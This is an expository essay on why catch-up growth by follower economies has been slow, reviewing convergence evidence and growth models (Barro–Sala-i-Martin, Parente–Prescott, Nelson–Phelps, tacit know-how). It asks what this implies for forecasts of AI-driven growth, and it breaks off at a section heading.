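# Copying technology versus inventing it: what limits catch-up growth, and what that means for growth driven by AI

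## Catching up, copying and inventing: the question and its terms

Catch-up growth happens when a country that lags behind the world's most productive economies adopts technology they already use. Economists call the most productive technology in use, and the countries that use it, the frontier. A country at the frontier can raise its productivity only by finding something new, while a country behind it can adopt steel mills, hybrid seeds, container ports and accounting systems that others have already invented and refined. Pritchett (1997), in *Divergence, Big Time*, credits the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron with popularising the idea of an "advantage to backwardness", which is that a country far behind ought to be able to grow very fast because it has a great deal to adopt.

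The fastest followers grew quickly, but not as quickly as that thought might suggest. If a country with a fifth of the leader's income per head grows by 7 per cent a year while the leader grows by 2, it needs about 34 years to draw level. At 20 per cent a year it would need ten. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China grew at roughly 7 per cent, and no large country has sustained a rate close to 20. Even these four were exceptions. Most poor countries could in principle have used the same machines and methods, but they fell further behind for most of the twentieth century. So we need to explain both why the best performers took decades to catch up using technology that already existed, and why most countries did not close the gap at all.

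### Splitting growth into its parts

Economists break a country's growth into contributions from its inputs and a remainder, an exercise they call growth accounting. In its simplest form:

growth of output = *a* × growth of capital + (1 − *a*) × growth of labour + growth of TFP

Here *a* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of capital and labour. Suppose output grows by 8 per cent in one year, the stock of machines and buildings by 12 per cent, and hours worked by 3 per cent. With *a* at one third, capital accounts for 4 of the 8 percentage points of output growth and labour for 2. The remaining 2 are TFP growth.

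Nobody observes TFP directly. It is whatever remains after the subtraction, so it includes errors in the other figures and gains that owe little to new technology, such as those from workers leaving overcrowded farms for factories. It can also miss copying. When a country buys a foreign loom, the loom is recorded as capital, so a good part of what an onlooker would call adopting technology shows up in the capital term. Low TFP growth in a booming economy is therefore weak evidence that the economy copied little.

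### Five degrees of help

The difficulty of reproducing a technology depends on what the newcomer has to go on. Bread will do as an example. Imagine a household that has only ever eaten flatbread, and give it more help at each step:

1. No knowledge at all. Nobody in the house has heard of any other bread. Someone leaves the dough out too long, bakes it anyway, and finds that it has risen.
2. Knowing only that the thing can be done. A traveller mentions that people over the mountains eat bread that is soft and full of holes.
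3. Having a product to take apart. The traveller brings a loaf, which the household can cut open, smell and taste.
4. Having documents. A recipe arrives, with quantities, times and the heat of the oven.
5. Having the people who made it. A baker comes to stay for a month and corrects the household's kneading.

"Copying" covers the last four, from the traveller's rumour to the visiting baker. Independent invention means developing a technology without access to anyone else's product, documents or people. The two overlap at the rumour, because a household that has only heard of risen bread copies the aim but has to invent the method. In real cases, people often have some kinds of access but not others. A factory may have the imported machine and its manual but nobody who has ever run one.

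In the literature, codified knowledge is knowledge that someone has written down so that a stranger can use it, as in manuals, drawings and patents. Tacit know-how is the ability to do something that its holder cannot fully put into words. For example, a baker can tell by pressing dough that it needs to rise for longer than the hour given in the recipe. One of the main points on which explanations of slow catch-up differ is how much of a modern industry depends on tacit know-how and how long that know-how takes to acquire.

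### The fastest decades

The table gives growth in income per head for the four best-known followers. The growth rates in all but the last row come from Pritchett, who used standard historical and cross-country datasets. The doubling times are calculated from the growth rates and are roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate.

| Economy | Period | Growth of income per head, per year | Years to double |
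|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1960–80 | 6.3% | 11 |
| Taiwan | from 1960, about three decades | 6.3% | 11 |
| South Korea | 1960–92 | 6.9% | 10 |
| South Korea | 1980–94 | 7.7% | 9 |
| China | 1980–94 | 6.5% | 11 |
| China | 2000–10 | 9.7% | 7½ |

Long averages hide periods of faster growth. Japan's average includes the oil shocks of the 1970s, and its economy grew faster in the 1960s. Even so, it is hard to find a decade in which growth per head averaged more than 10 per cent a year in any sizeable economy that was not pumping oil or recovering from a war.

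More countries pass a looser test. The Growth Commission, a panel of policymakers and economists under Michael Spence, looked for economies whose total output had grown by at least 7 per cent a year for at least 25 years since the Second World War. It found 13, which the Asian Century Institute's *Asia's growth miracle* (2014) lists as Botswana, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Korea, Malaysia, Malta, Oman, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand. Total output also rises with population, so when population is growing, income per head grows more slowly than output. Botswana had diamonds and Oman had oil. Pritchett's figures show that Brazil's income per head grew by 4.1 per cent a year in 1960–79 but then shrank by half a per cent a year until 1994.

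Brazil's experience is more typical than South Korea's. *Asiaphoria Meet Regression to the Mean*, a paper by Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, reports that growth rates persist very little from one period to the next, and that spells of super-rapid growth tend to be short and to end in a slowdown. Japan's spell was long, but it ended before income per head reached the American level. Japanese income per head was about 20 per cent of that level in 1950, according to the economist Arnold Kling. A column by Keun Lee at interest.co.nz (2026) puts it at 86 per cent in the early 1990s and 63 per cent in 2026. The two sources may not measure income in quite the same way, but together they show the gap narrowing for some forty years and then widening for thirty-odd years.

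### Two centuries of divergence

In 1776, income per head in the richest country, probably the Netherlands, was about four times that in the poorest, according to Project Syndicate's *In Search of Convergence*. Pritchett puts this ratio at just under 9 in 1870, 38.5 in 1960 and 45.2 in 1990.

Almost no poor country has national accounts that go back to 1870, so Pritchett estimated the lowest income a country could have had then. He put this floor at $250 a head in 1985 dollars, adjusted for the lower prices in poor countries. Below that, people could not have eaten enough to work, and too many infants would have died for the population to hold steady. No country has stayed below it for long since records began. American income per head rose roughly fourfold between 1870 and 1960, so any country that started at or above the floor and kept pace must have reached at least $1,000 by 1960. Of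 the 125 countries with data, 42 had not, so they must have grown more slowly than the United States. This conclusion holds even if the floor is off by a good deal, and because the floor is a minimum, the true divergence was probably larger than he calculated.

The same reasoning gives a yardstick for fast growth. A country that started at the floor in 1870 and caught up with the United States by 1960 would have grown by 4.2 per cent a year, so no country can have grown faster than that over the whole period. Between 1960 and 1990, 11 of 108 developing countries grew faster than 4.2 per cent a year, while 16 ended the period poorer than they began it.

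Earlier studies had found convergence, but they had looked at countries that were rich by the time they were studied. Among 17 of these countries, the poorest in 1870 grew fastest afterwards. Pritchett, following the economist Bradford De Long, notes that this is almost true by definition, because a country that was poor in 1870 and is rich today must have caught up. Countries that failed to catch up were left out of the sample.

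Pritchett's older figures also show that Japan, the poorest of the 17 in 1870, grew by only 1.9 per cent a year from then until 1960, barely faster than the rest. China grew by 0.6 per cent a year over the same ninety years, and Korea by 0.7 per cent from 1900. All three had frontier technology to copy throughout, and all three later grew several times faster. Wars and colonial rule account for some of this difference, but the later acceleration did not happen simply because technology worth copying had come into existence.

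### The dispute over convergence since 1990

Kremer, Willis and You (2021) begin *Converging to Convergence* by noting that the evidence by the 1990s was hard to reconcile with any theory in which copying is easier than inventing. They revisited the question with 25 more years of data, comparing countries' incomes per head in each starting year since 1960 with their growth over the following decade. They did not adjust for differences in schooling, investment or government, which is why economists call the result unconditional (or absolute) convergence. Incomes were still diverging at 0.5 per cent a year in 1985–95, but were converging at 0.7 per cent a year in 2005–15.

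The direction has changed, but convergence is very slow. At 0.7 per cent a year, a country with a sixteenth of the rich countries' income would take about a century to reach a quarter of it. When economists compare only countries with similar schooling, policies and other conditions (conditional convergence), the usual estimate is nearer 2 per cent, which would shorten that to about 35 years.

Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, also find that poor countries have been catching up slowly since the mid-1990s. They attribute this mainly to faster growth in the developing world, whereas Kremer and colleagues also give weight to a slowdown at the frontier. Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, an IMF working paper, estimates the income that each country's investment, demography and schooling would support, and finds that countries above that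 level later tend to slip back towards it. He attributes close to a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019 to this compression near the top. The figure depends heavily on how well three or four variables capture the income a country can sustain, but if it is even roughly right, a fair part of measured convergence did not come from countries catching up.

Other economists doubt the finding itself. Paul Johnson and Chris Papageorgiou found no unconditional convergence in a 2020 survey. Kremer and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the survey's fixed starting point of 1960, which makes the change in recent decades harder to see. In *Converging to Converge?*, Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina object to the method. They argue for including country fixed effects, which allow each country a separate long-run income level, and find that the results depend on leaving these out. Kremer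 and colleagues reply that fixed effects absorb the differences at issue. Their reply seems right on the narrow question of whether poor countries are gaining on rich ones, because a test with fixed effects can show Chad approaching its own low long-run income level even if it isn't catching up with rich countries. The objection has more force against claims about *why* countries gain.

Newer data make the period of convergence look shorter. Paul and Sumner, of the University of Manchester and King's College London, track inequality between countries with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all equal) to 1. With each country counted once, it fell from about 0.60 in 1990 to 0.52 in 2015 and has been flat since. With countries weighted by population and China and India left out, it rose from about 0.55 to over 0.62 by 2024. They conclude that convergence was largely due to those two countries.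 This conclusion fits the population-weighted measure better than the unweighted one, because two countries have little effect on a measure that counts each country once.

A World Bank blog post dates the turn to about the same time, with income per head in developing economies other than China and India growing half a percentage point a year more slowly than in rich ones since 2014. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), published in June, projects nearly a decade of lost convergence for the same group after a series of shocks since 2019, including the current energy crisis. Fortune (2026) reports from that edition that nearly half of developing economies have failed to narrow the gap since 2019. The Bank expects total output to grow this year by 6.6 per cent in India and by 4.2 per cent in China, less than half China's pace in the 2000s. Some of the stall may pass with the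 shocks, but it began before them, and Kremer and colleagues had warned against projecting the trend forward.

### The question about AI

Forecasts of what AI will do to growth differ by a factor of hundreds. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, compares Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years with the investment firm ARK Invest's forecast of 7 per cent annual growth and the research group Epoch AI's suggestion that growth could exceed 20 per cent once certain preconditions hold. Others discuss explosive growth, which usually means that the world economy grows by 30 per cent a year or more, about ten times today's rate. Harford points out that countries such as China, Japan and South Korea achieved 7 per cent growth while they were catching up. Catch-up growth is therefore the closest thing history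 offers to a test of the faster forecasts. These countries could draw on a century's worth of existing ideas, yet they rarely grew by more than 10 per cent a year. Does the same limit apply to an economy in which AI supplies the new technology? It might, if what held these countries back was the time it takes to build plants, train people and learn by doing. If they instead lacked something that AI could provide, such as skilled labour, their record would be much weaker evidence of a limit on AI-driven growth.

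## The view that copying is cheap and the limit lies elsewhere

Ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time without leaving less of it for others. A mill in Osaka and a mill in Seoul cannot run the same loom at once, but both can use its design. The firm that invented the loom also paid for the prototypes that failed, whereas a follower pays only for the version that worked. The economist Santacreu points to China, India and Ireland, which grew much faster than average while importing many more varieties of goods and spending little on research of their own. About 80 per cent of the world's innovative activity takes place in a small group of countries, and other countries can use the results.

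If copying is cheap, slow catch-up must have another cause. Economists who take this view have proposed three: powerful groups keep the new technology out, the country lacks the capital and labour to use it, or the technology suits conditions that the country doesn't have.

### Veblen and Gerschenkron on coming late

The American economist Thorstein Veblen gave an early version of the argument in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915). He argued that Germany had taken over Britain's machine methods without the habits, rules and old equipment that had grown up around them. In one of his examples, British railway companies had built their sidings, terminals and loading sheds for small freight wagons, so no company could gain much by switching to larger ones on its own. A country laying its first track could choose larger wagons from the start. In Veblen's account, latecomers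 save the cost of discovery and also have less old equipment to scrap.

Gerschenkron, in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), added that the advantage grows with distance from the frontier. Russia started late, and its industrial output grew by around 8 per cent a year in the 1890s. Followers also tended to borrow the newest methods. German blast furnaces soon outclassed English ones, and by the early twentieth century southern Russia's were overtaking Germany's in equipment. Gerschenkron attributed this to a shortage of workers used to factory discipline, which made labour-saving machines worth having even if wages were low.

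He did not think this happened automatically. Britain had financed its early factories largely from private fortunes and retained profits, which poorer countries lacked. Germany relied on large investment banks instead, and in Russia, where even banks could not raise enough, the state raised the money through taxes. Backwardness gave a country a large potential gain, but the growth spurt came only when the country found a substitute for what it lacked.

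Stokey (2012), in *Catching Up and Falling Behind*, looks for the advantage in the time that countries took to double their income per head from $2,000 to $4,000. Among the 61 countries that had reached $4,000 by 2008, those that passed $2,000 later generally doubled faster. She notes that this comparison is biased because it leaves out recent starters that are growing slowly and have not yet reached $4,000. The earliest countries to pass $2,000 were at or near the frontier, so they had to wait for new inventions. The pattern may therefore show only that copying is faster than inventing, not that a longer list of things to copy makes copying faster still.

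China's record bears on that second claim. *The Neoclassical Growth of China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2026) compares China, Taiwan and South Korea with Japan, starting each from the year it reached Japan's 1950 income per head. China reached that level in 1995, with 45 more years of the world's inventions to draw on than Japan had in 1950. Yet almost thirty years after their starting points, China and Japan had nearly the same income per head. Taiwan was level with them and South Korea was somewhat ahead. So at least among the best performers, a larger backlog of inventions to copy did not bring noticeably faster growth.

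### A model in which copying gets dearer

*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin 1995, journal version 1997) offers an explanation for why a follower country's growth slows as it catches up with the leader. In its model of one leader and one follower, firms in the leading country invent new products, such as an alloy or a machine tool, and a wider range of these products lets workers produce more. Each invention costs the same amount, η, and earns its owner a yearly profit π, so the return on inventing is π/η. This return determines how much the leader invests in new products and therefore how fast it grows.

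The follower can copy the leader's products at a cost ν. This cost depends on how many products the follower already has (N₂) compared with the leader (N₁). A simple form is

ν = η × (N₂/N₁)^σ, with σ greater than zero.

A follower with few of the leader's products pays far less to copy another than the leader paid to invent it. Firms copy the easy products first, so as the ratio of the follower's products to the leader's (N₂/N₁) rises, the remaining products are harder to copy, and the cost of copying (ν) rises towards the cost of inventing (η).

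The rising cost reduces the return on copying, which is

r₂ = π₂/ν + the growth rate of ν.

The first term is the profit on a copied product as a share of what it cost to copy. The second is the capital gain on products already copied, which become more valuable as copying gets more expensive. When r₂ is high, households save and invest more, and their consumption grows at the rate (r₂ − ρ)/θ, where ρ measures impatience and θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. As the follower copies more of the backlog, r₂ falls and growth slows. The slowdown ends when the return on copying falls to the return on inventing in the leading country. From then on, the two countries grow at the same rate and the gap stays constant.

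The size of that final gap depends on π₂, the profit a product earns in the follower. Heavy taxes, insecure property rights or a small market all lower π₂, and a country with a low π₂ stops gaining on the leader while it is still far behind. After that, it copies only as fast as the leader invents. The model therefore produces only conditional convergence.

Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 1 and every country spends enough on new products to expand its range by 2 per cent a year at the full cost of invention. A follower with a fifth of the leader's products pays a fifth of that cost for each copy, so its range grows by 10 per cent a year. Growth slows to 4 per cent when it has half the leader's products and to 2.5 per cent when it has four fifths. Starting from a fifth, the follower takes about 23 years to reach a half and about 69 years to reach four fifths. If it spent twice as much,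 its range would at first grow by 20 per cent a year and would match the leader's in about 29 years.

So catching up can take decades even when copying is cheap, and the model sets no fixed limit on its speed. How fast a follower grows depends on how much it spends and how steeply the cost rises, and the theory doesn't determine either. It also doesn't specify what ν consists of, which might be the price of licences and equipment or the wages of people who spend years learning to run a plant. Someone who believes that know-how is the obstacle could accept every equation and argue that ν is large.

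### Interests that keep technology out

The first proposed answer is that somebody deliberately makes adoption more expensive. *Barriers to Technology Adoption and Development* (Parente and Prescott, 1994) models a firm that must invest to move to a better technology. The investment gets cheaper as the world's stock of knowledge grows, and more expensive as the barriers in the firm's own country rise. Parente and Prescott set the model's parameters to match steady American growth and Japan's post-war boom. They then calculated how much barriers would have to differ between countries to produce the observed income gaps, and concluded that the differences were not implausibly large. This shows that barriers could explain the gaps, but not that they do, because Parente and Prescott inferred the size of the barriers from incomes instead of measuring it.

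Their later paper, *Monopoly Rights* (1999), and book, *Barriers to Riches* (2000), described where barriers might come from. Suppose the workers who operate an industry's existing process have the exclusive right to supply labour to it, and can set its wages and staffing rules. A firm with a better process wouldn't need these workers' skills, so they have good reason to fight it through strikes, licensing rules or the courts. The firm must spend money to overcome this resistance, often more than the new process is worth. In their model, ending such arrangements could roughly triple output with no increase in inputs.

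Even a gain of that size may not buy off the losers, because they can't be sure of getting the money. If output tripled, the winners could pay the old workers more than they earned before and still be better off. But the workers would have to give up their power to block the new process before they received most of the money, and they will refuse the deal if they foresee that nobody could force the owners to keep paying once the new machines were running.

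Rulers can also lose from new technology, and they have more at stake. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that it can weaken a ruler's hold on power by creating rich merchants, large cities and organised workers. In their account, rulers who face strong competition allow new technology because they would otherwise lose office to someone who will. Rulers whom nobody can remove also allow it, because they will still be there to tax the proceeds. Rulers are most likely to block it when they face little competition but could still lose their position if society changed. They put the monarchies of Russia and Austria-Hungary in this last group. Both were slow to permit railways and factories in the early nineteenth century, partly for fear of revolution. Russia changed course after it lost the Crimean War, when military weakness had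 become the greater danger.

Stokey works out what a barrier does to a country over time. Her equation for the growth of a country's technology is

growth of *A* = (*c*/*B*) × (*H*/*W*) × (1 − *A*/*W*) − δ

where *A* is the country's technology, *W* the frontier's, *H* the average skill of its people and *B* the barrier, which stands for tariffs, taxes, capital controls and any other policy that slows the inflow of ideas. The letter *c* is a constant, and δ is the rate at which a country loses technology that it doesn't renew. The term 1 − *A*/*W* is the advantage of backwardness. The term *H*/*W* works against it, since a population with little schooling takes in less of what is available (one version of what economists call absorptive capacity).

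The model has two long-run outcomes. With a low barrier and a reasonable starting point, a country ends up growing as fast as the frontier, a fixed distance behind it. With a high enough barrier, the inflow cannot make up for the losses, and the country sinks to a minimum level of technology that does not rise with the frontier. In this model, a very poor country either takes off or falls ever further behind; it cannot settle into modest, steady growth. Stokey's simulations show rapid growth after a country lowers its barriers, and a lost decade with a permanent loss of income when it raises them again. Bulgaria, Jamaica, Iran and Gabon are among the countries that grew very fast for twenty years and then lost all the ground they had gained on the United States, though the wars, debts and oil prices of those years could explain this pattern instead.

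In the simulations, lowering the barrier also raises growth much more than subsidising education does. Schooling takes people out of production and builds up slowly, while technology starts to flow in and raise output as soon as the barrier falls. That result depends on treating technology as a public good, which every firm in the country can use once it arrives. If each firm had to learn the technology for itself, lowering the barrier would raise output more slowly.

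### Shortages of capital and labour

A country may welcome a new technology but be unable to pay for it. Much technology comes in the form of equipment, and a steel mill needs a port, a power station and several thousand reliable workers. On this account, the fast-growing countries grew fast because they acquired these inputs quickly. Paul Krugman made the case in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), drawing on growth accounts by the economist Alwyn Young. Between 1966 and 1990 the employed share of Singapore's population rose from 27 to 51 per cent, and investment rose from 11 to more than 40 per cent of output. Total factor productivity contributed next to nothing to growth. A country can only grow this way once, because the employed share cannot double again.

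Scarce capital cannot fully explain the gap between rich and poor countries, however. In a comparison that Stokey cites, output per worker in the richest country is 35 times that in the poorest. Differences in physical capital and schooling account for a factor of 4.5, and TFP accounts for the remaining 7.7. If poor countries had the same technology as rich ones and lacked only machines, each new machine would also earn an enormous return. As Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues note, standard growth models imply returns on capital of around 500 per cent for a country as poor as China was in 1978, but investors found far lower returns.

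Their own paper repairs the standard model by adding a path for TFP. China's output in year *t* is

*Y* = *K*^θ × (λ*A*\**L*)^(1−θ)

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *A*\* is American technology and λ is China's technology as a fraction of America's. The exponent θ, capital's share of income, is one half. Households look ahead and choose how much to consume and how much to invest, as in the model that Frank Ramsey, David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans developed. The model has no banks, foreign investors, industrial policy or farms. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues take λ from the data up to 2023, let the households respond, and find that the model tracks China's rise from 2.6 per cent of American income per head in 1978 to 30 per cent in 2023. With modest changes to its parameters it also does reasonably well for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

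Given the path of productivity, Chinese households and firms invested roughly as much as the theory predicts until 2008, so no special shortage of savings seems to have held growth back. It is also not clear that more capital would have helped. When the economists fix investment at 44 per cent of output, its actual level in 2009, the model predicts faster growth after that year than China achieved. They attribute the gap to overstated investment figures and to low-return projects funded by local governments and others.

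The share of growth attributed to TFP depends on the accounting method. Income per head grew by 7.68 per cent a year in the national accounts, and TFP grew by 3.05 per cent. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues attribute about 80 per cent of the growth in income per head to TFP, because they include the investment that higher productivity led to. Applying the simpler formula from the previous section to the same figures gives about 40 per cent.

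| Source of China's growth per head, 1978–2023 | Share, counting induced investment as TFP | Share, simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | 80% | 40% |
| Capital | 17% | 58% |
| Higher share of people in work | 4% | 2% |

Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. The first is closer to what would have happened if Chinese productivity had never risen, since investment would then have dried up too. The second is closer to what the productivity gains would have achieved without the new factories. Neither figure alone shows whether technology or capital drove China's growth.

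The model also doesn't explain why λ followed the path it did, and the economists who built it say they are agnostic about the causes. They leave open why Chinese productivity was so low in 1978, when most of the technology China later adopted already existed, and why TFP then grew by 3 per cent a year rather than 10. They also leave open why TFP stopped gaining on America's at such different levels, which were 55 per cent of the American level in Japan, just under two thirds in South Korea and 81 per cent in Taiwan. Either falling barriers or a slow accumulation of know-how could produce a path like China's. The model's good fit is also a little less impressive than it looks, because the economists chose the base year for their TFP series that brought the model's incomes closest to the actual ones.

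The forecasts depend heavily on Chinese TFP, even with the same saving behaviour. If TFP stays at about 45 per cent of the American level, income per head reaches 38 per cent of America's by 2100. If it rises towards 70 per cent, the average of the three neighbours, income per head reaches 72 per cent.

### Technology made for somewhere else

A third group of economists accepts that technical knowledge spreads freely but doubts that it is equally useful everywhere. *Technological Diffusion, Conditional Convergence, and Economic Growth* reports strong evidence that technology spreads between countries, and differences in TFP that persist in the long run. It attributes these differences to institutions and geography, and only the role of institutions fits the explanation based on barriers.

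Susanto Basu and David Weil's *Appropriate Technology and Growth* (1998) starts from the observation that improving one way of doing a job may not improve another. Better magnetic levitation trains in Japan do not help a cart driver in Bangladesh. In the paper's model, each level of capital per worker has its own technique, and experience with one technique improves only that technique and those used at similar levels of capital. Rich countries keep improving techniques that use a lot of capital. A poor country is free to use any of these techniques but has no reason to, because it lacks the capital that would make them profitable.

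If that country begins to save more, its capital per worker rises to levels that richer countries once had, and it can use techniques that they have already improved. Its TFP then rises along with its capital, even though no barrier has fallen. This is one possible explanation for the unexplained path in the China model. If it is right, separating the contribution of capital from that of technology is misleading, because the country had to build up capital before the technology was useful.

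Skills can create the same mismatch. In *Productivity Differences* (2001), Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti suppose that all countries have access to the same technology, but that inventors in rich countries design it for the skilled workers there. Firms in poor countries get less out of this technology because they give the same tasks to workers with less training. Inventors have little reason to design for those workers, since poor countries enforce patents weakly and inventors could earn little from selling there. Barro and Sala-i-Martin warned that weak property rights give followers too much incentive to copy and leaders too little to invent. In Acemoglu and Zilibotti's account, weak property rights also affect what the leaders invent, so a country that copies for free may find that little of what it can copy suits its workers.

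Farming offers the clearest measurements, because biologists know which pests live where. Researchers have studied the western corn rootworm, which attacks maize in the United States, far more than the maize stalk borer of sub-Saharan Africa. In *Inappropriate Technology*, a working paper of the early 2020s, Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry compare the pests and diseases that each crop faces in different countries. Where these differ more from the ones in the countries that develop new varieties, fewer of those varieties spread and farmers produce less. They estimate that this mismatch explains 15 to 20 per cent of the differences in farm productivity between countries, which is a substantial share for one cause but leaves at least 80 per cent to others. The effect may also be weaker in industry, since equipment such as a lathe works much the same in different countries.

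### What the view predicts

If copying is cheap, adoption should be quick once the obstacle to it is removed. If the obstacle is protected interests, output should jump within a few years of a reform, with the largest gains in the industries that had the strongest protection. If it is a lack of capital, a foreign company that brings its own money should be able to run a plant in a poor country about as well as at home. If it is that technology doesn't suit local conditions, technology should spread fastest between countries with similar climates and skills, and a poor country should gain when a country resembling it becomes a centre of invention.

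China's experience after 1978 at least partly supports this view. Its leaders relaxed many controls, and by 2023 income per head had grown more than tenfold relative to America's. But it took 45 years to reach 30 per cent of the American level. Defenders of the view can correctly reply that the reforms were gradual and many barriers remain, but they can give the same reply for any country that adopts slowly, as long as economists infer barriers from low productivity. Harder tests come from places where someone had permission, money and a technology that suited local conditions, including field experiments in which researchers offered firms better methods for free. If adoption still took years in these cases, copying itself must be expensive.

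## The view that copying is slow because know-how must be learned

A firm can have permission, money and a suitable machine and still fail to make a product because nobody there has made it before. Several economists think this is the usual reason copying is slow. They think most of the cost of copying is the cost of learning, and that much of this learning comes only with practice.

### Knowing more than one can tell

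The idea of tacit know-how comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose best-known line is that we know more than we can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers left, and how sharply depends on the lean and the speed. Few cyclists could state this rule, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off. Polanyi saw the same problem in industry. In Hungary, an imported machine for blowing light bulbs ran for a year without producing one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

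Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter applied the idea to whole firms in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that a firm's know-how lies in its routines, the regular ways its people schedule work, check quality and deal with breakdowns. No single employee knows all of a routine, and it survives only as long as people keep carrying it out. A company building a second plant can send engineers back to the first whenever something goes wrong. A rival trying to copy it can't look inside the original plant, so it must work out the answer itself.

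Robert Evenson and Larry Westphal, in *Technological Change and Technology Strategy* (1995), stressed that people also have to adapt a technology to each place. A cement works designed for one quarry's limestone and a steady power supply needs changes before it runs well on different stone with frequent power cuts. The theory of appropriate technology also starts from differences between places, but in that theory the obstacle is that the technology wouldn't be profitable. In Evenson and Westphal's account, it may be very profitable once adapted. Adapting it takes people who understand why the original design works, because a manual that lists the settings is little help when the settings have to change.

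Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann argues that poor countries stay poor because they lack know-how. In *The Mismeasure of Technology* (Project Syndicate, 2014), he observes that anyone can ship a device or post a blueprint online, so technology should be everywhere by now if it consisted only of devices and blueprints. Acemoglu and Robinson blame rulers who keep technology out. Hausmann accepts that this happens, but points out that some governments, such as South Africa's after apartheid, wanted growth for everyone and failed to get it. They promoted schools, free trade, property rights and the internet, but their economies still stagnated.

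In his view they lacked know-how, which he describes as wiring in the brain that may take years of practice to form. The tennis player Rafael Nadal can't put into words how he returns a serve, and an explanation wouldn't make anyone else better at it. Know-how therefore reaches a new place when people who have it move there and train others. Modern production makes this even slower because it needs many kinds of know-how at once. Three string players can become a quartet by finding a fourth, but a quartet can't become an orchestra in one step because it lacks most of the instruments and players. Similarly, a country can't copy Amazon until many of its people have internet access, credit cards and a delivery service.

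Jonathan Perraton and Iona Tarrant had asked in a 2007 article what tacit knowledge actually explains. In a comment under Hausmann's piece, Perraton complained that economists assume much knowledge is tacit without much evidence, and that the term is little more than a label for ignorance. Hausmann replied that know-how and codified knowledge are different kinds of thing. Someone may start learning a language by memorising its grammar, but a fluent speaker uses the rules only when in doubt. This is a good argument that tacit know-how exists, but it doesn't establish how much running a steel mill or a bank depends on it. Low productivity is no better evidence of missing know-how than it is of barriers.

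### Why a copier needs research of its own

Firms offer a better test than countries because many record their research spending. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know about related subjects. In one experiment they cite, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who were new to programming.

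Research and development (R&D) then both produces inventions and gives a firm's staff the background to understand other people's. Cohen and Levinthal had made this argument a year earlier in *Innovation and Learning* (1989). If a firm can use its rivals' findings only by doing research itself, it has a reason to do more research in industries where findings leak out. This works against the effect described by the usual theory, that firms in these industries do less research because their rivals share the benefit.

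They tested the idea on 1,719 business units belonging to 318 American manufacturing firms. They compared R&D spending as a share of sales in 1975–77 with research managers' answers to a survey about which sciences and outside sources mattered to their industry. Basic science is harder for a firm to use than applied science, because the scientists who produced it did not have the firm's problems in mind. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more where basic science matters more, and they did. Each extra point of relevance that managers gave a basic science, on a seven-point scale, was associated with R&D spending that was higher by 0.19 per cent of sales. Each extra point for an applied science was associated with spending that was lower by 0.08 per cent of sales. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms also spent more where findings leaked more easily, though this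 result was weaker under one of the statistical methods.

The test is indirect, since firms may do more research where basic science matters simply because there is more to discover there. It also covers only firms in a rich country, all of which had access to trained staff. Still, it makes it hard to believe that anyone who wants outside knowledge can use it without effort.

Absorptive capacity is also cumulative. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the knowledge it would need to notice what it is missing, and returning becomes more expensive as the field advances. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout. It can happen even when managers act sensibly at every step, because people who know little about a field have little reason to think it worth learning. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, extend the idea to countries to explain why some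 catch up and others fall further behind.

### The Nelson–Phelps model

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) set out the best-known model of a country that has to learn, before the term absorptive capacity was in use. It started from the experience of American farmers. Those with more education adopted new methods earlier because they could judge from farm journals and seed companies which ones were promising. Less educated farmers sensibly waited to see how their neighbours got on. So education shortens the time between the discovery of a method and its use, as well as making people better at a fixed job.

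Let *T* be the technology a country would have if everyone took up each new method at once, and *A* the technology it actually uses. Each year the country closes a fraction φ of the gap:

yearly increase in *A* = φ × (*T* − *A*)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth of *A* = φ × (*T*/*A* − 1)

More education raises φ. Suppose φ is 5 per cent and *T* grows by 2 per cent a year. While the gap is wide, *A* grows faster than *T*. This narrows the gap, which slows the growth of *A*. The gap stops narrowing when *A* also grows by 2 per cent, which requires *T*/*A* − 1 to equal 0.02/0.05. *T* is then 1.4 times *A*, so the country settles at 71 per cent of the frontier. With φ at 10 per cent, it would settle at 83 per cent.

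The model thus explains why a country with full access to frontier technology might never quite catch up. It works badly for countries far behind, because it predicts much faster catch-up than any country has achieved. At a tenth of the frontier, *T*/*A* − 1 is 9, so *A* should grow by 45 per cent a year at first and reach half the frontier's level in about 15 years.

Choosing a lower φ doesn't help. For a country at a tenth of the frontier to grow by a realistic 7 per cent, φ would have to be about 0.8 per cent, and the country would never get beyond 28 per cent of the frontier. Yet productivity in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan reached between 55 and 81 per cent of the American level. Nelson and Phelps called their models excessively simple and offered them as a starting point.

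### Learning from those who already know

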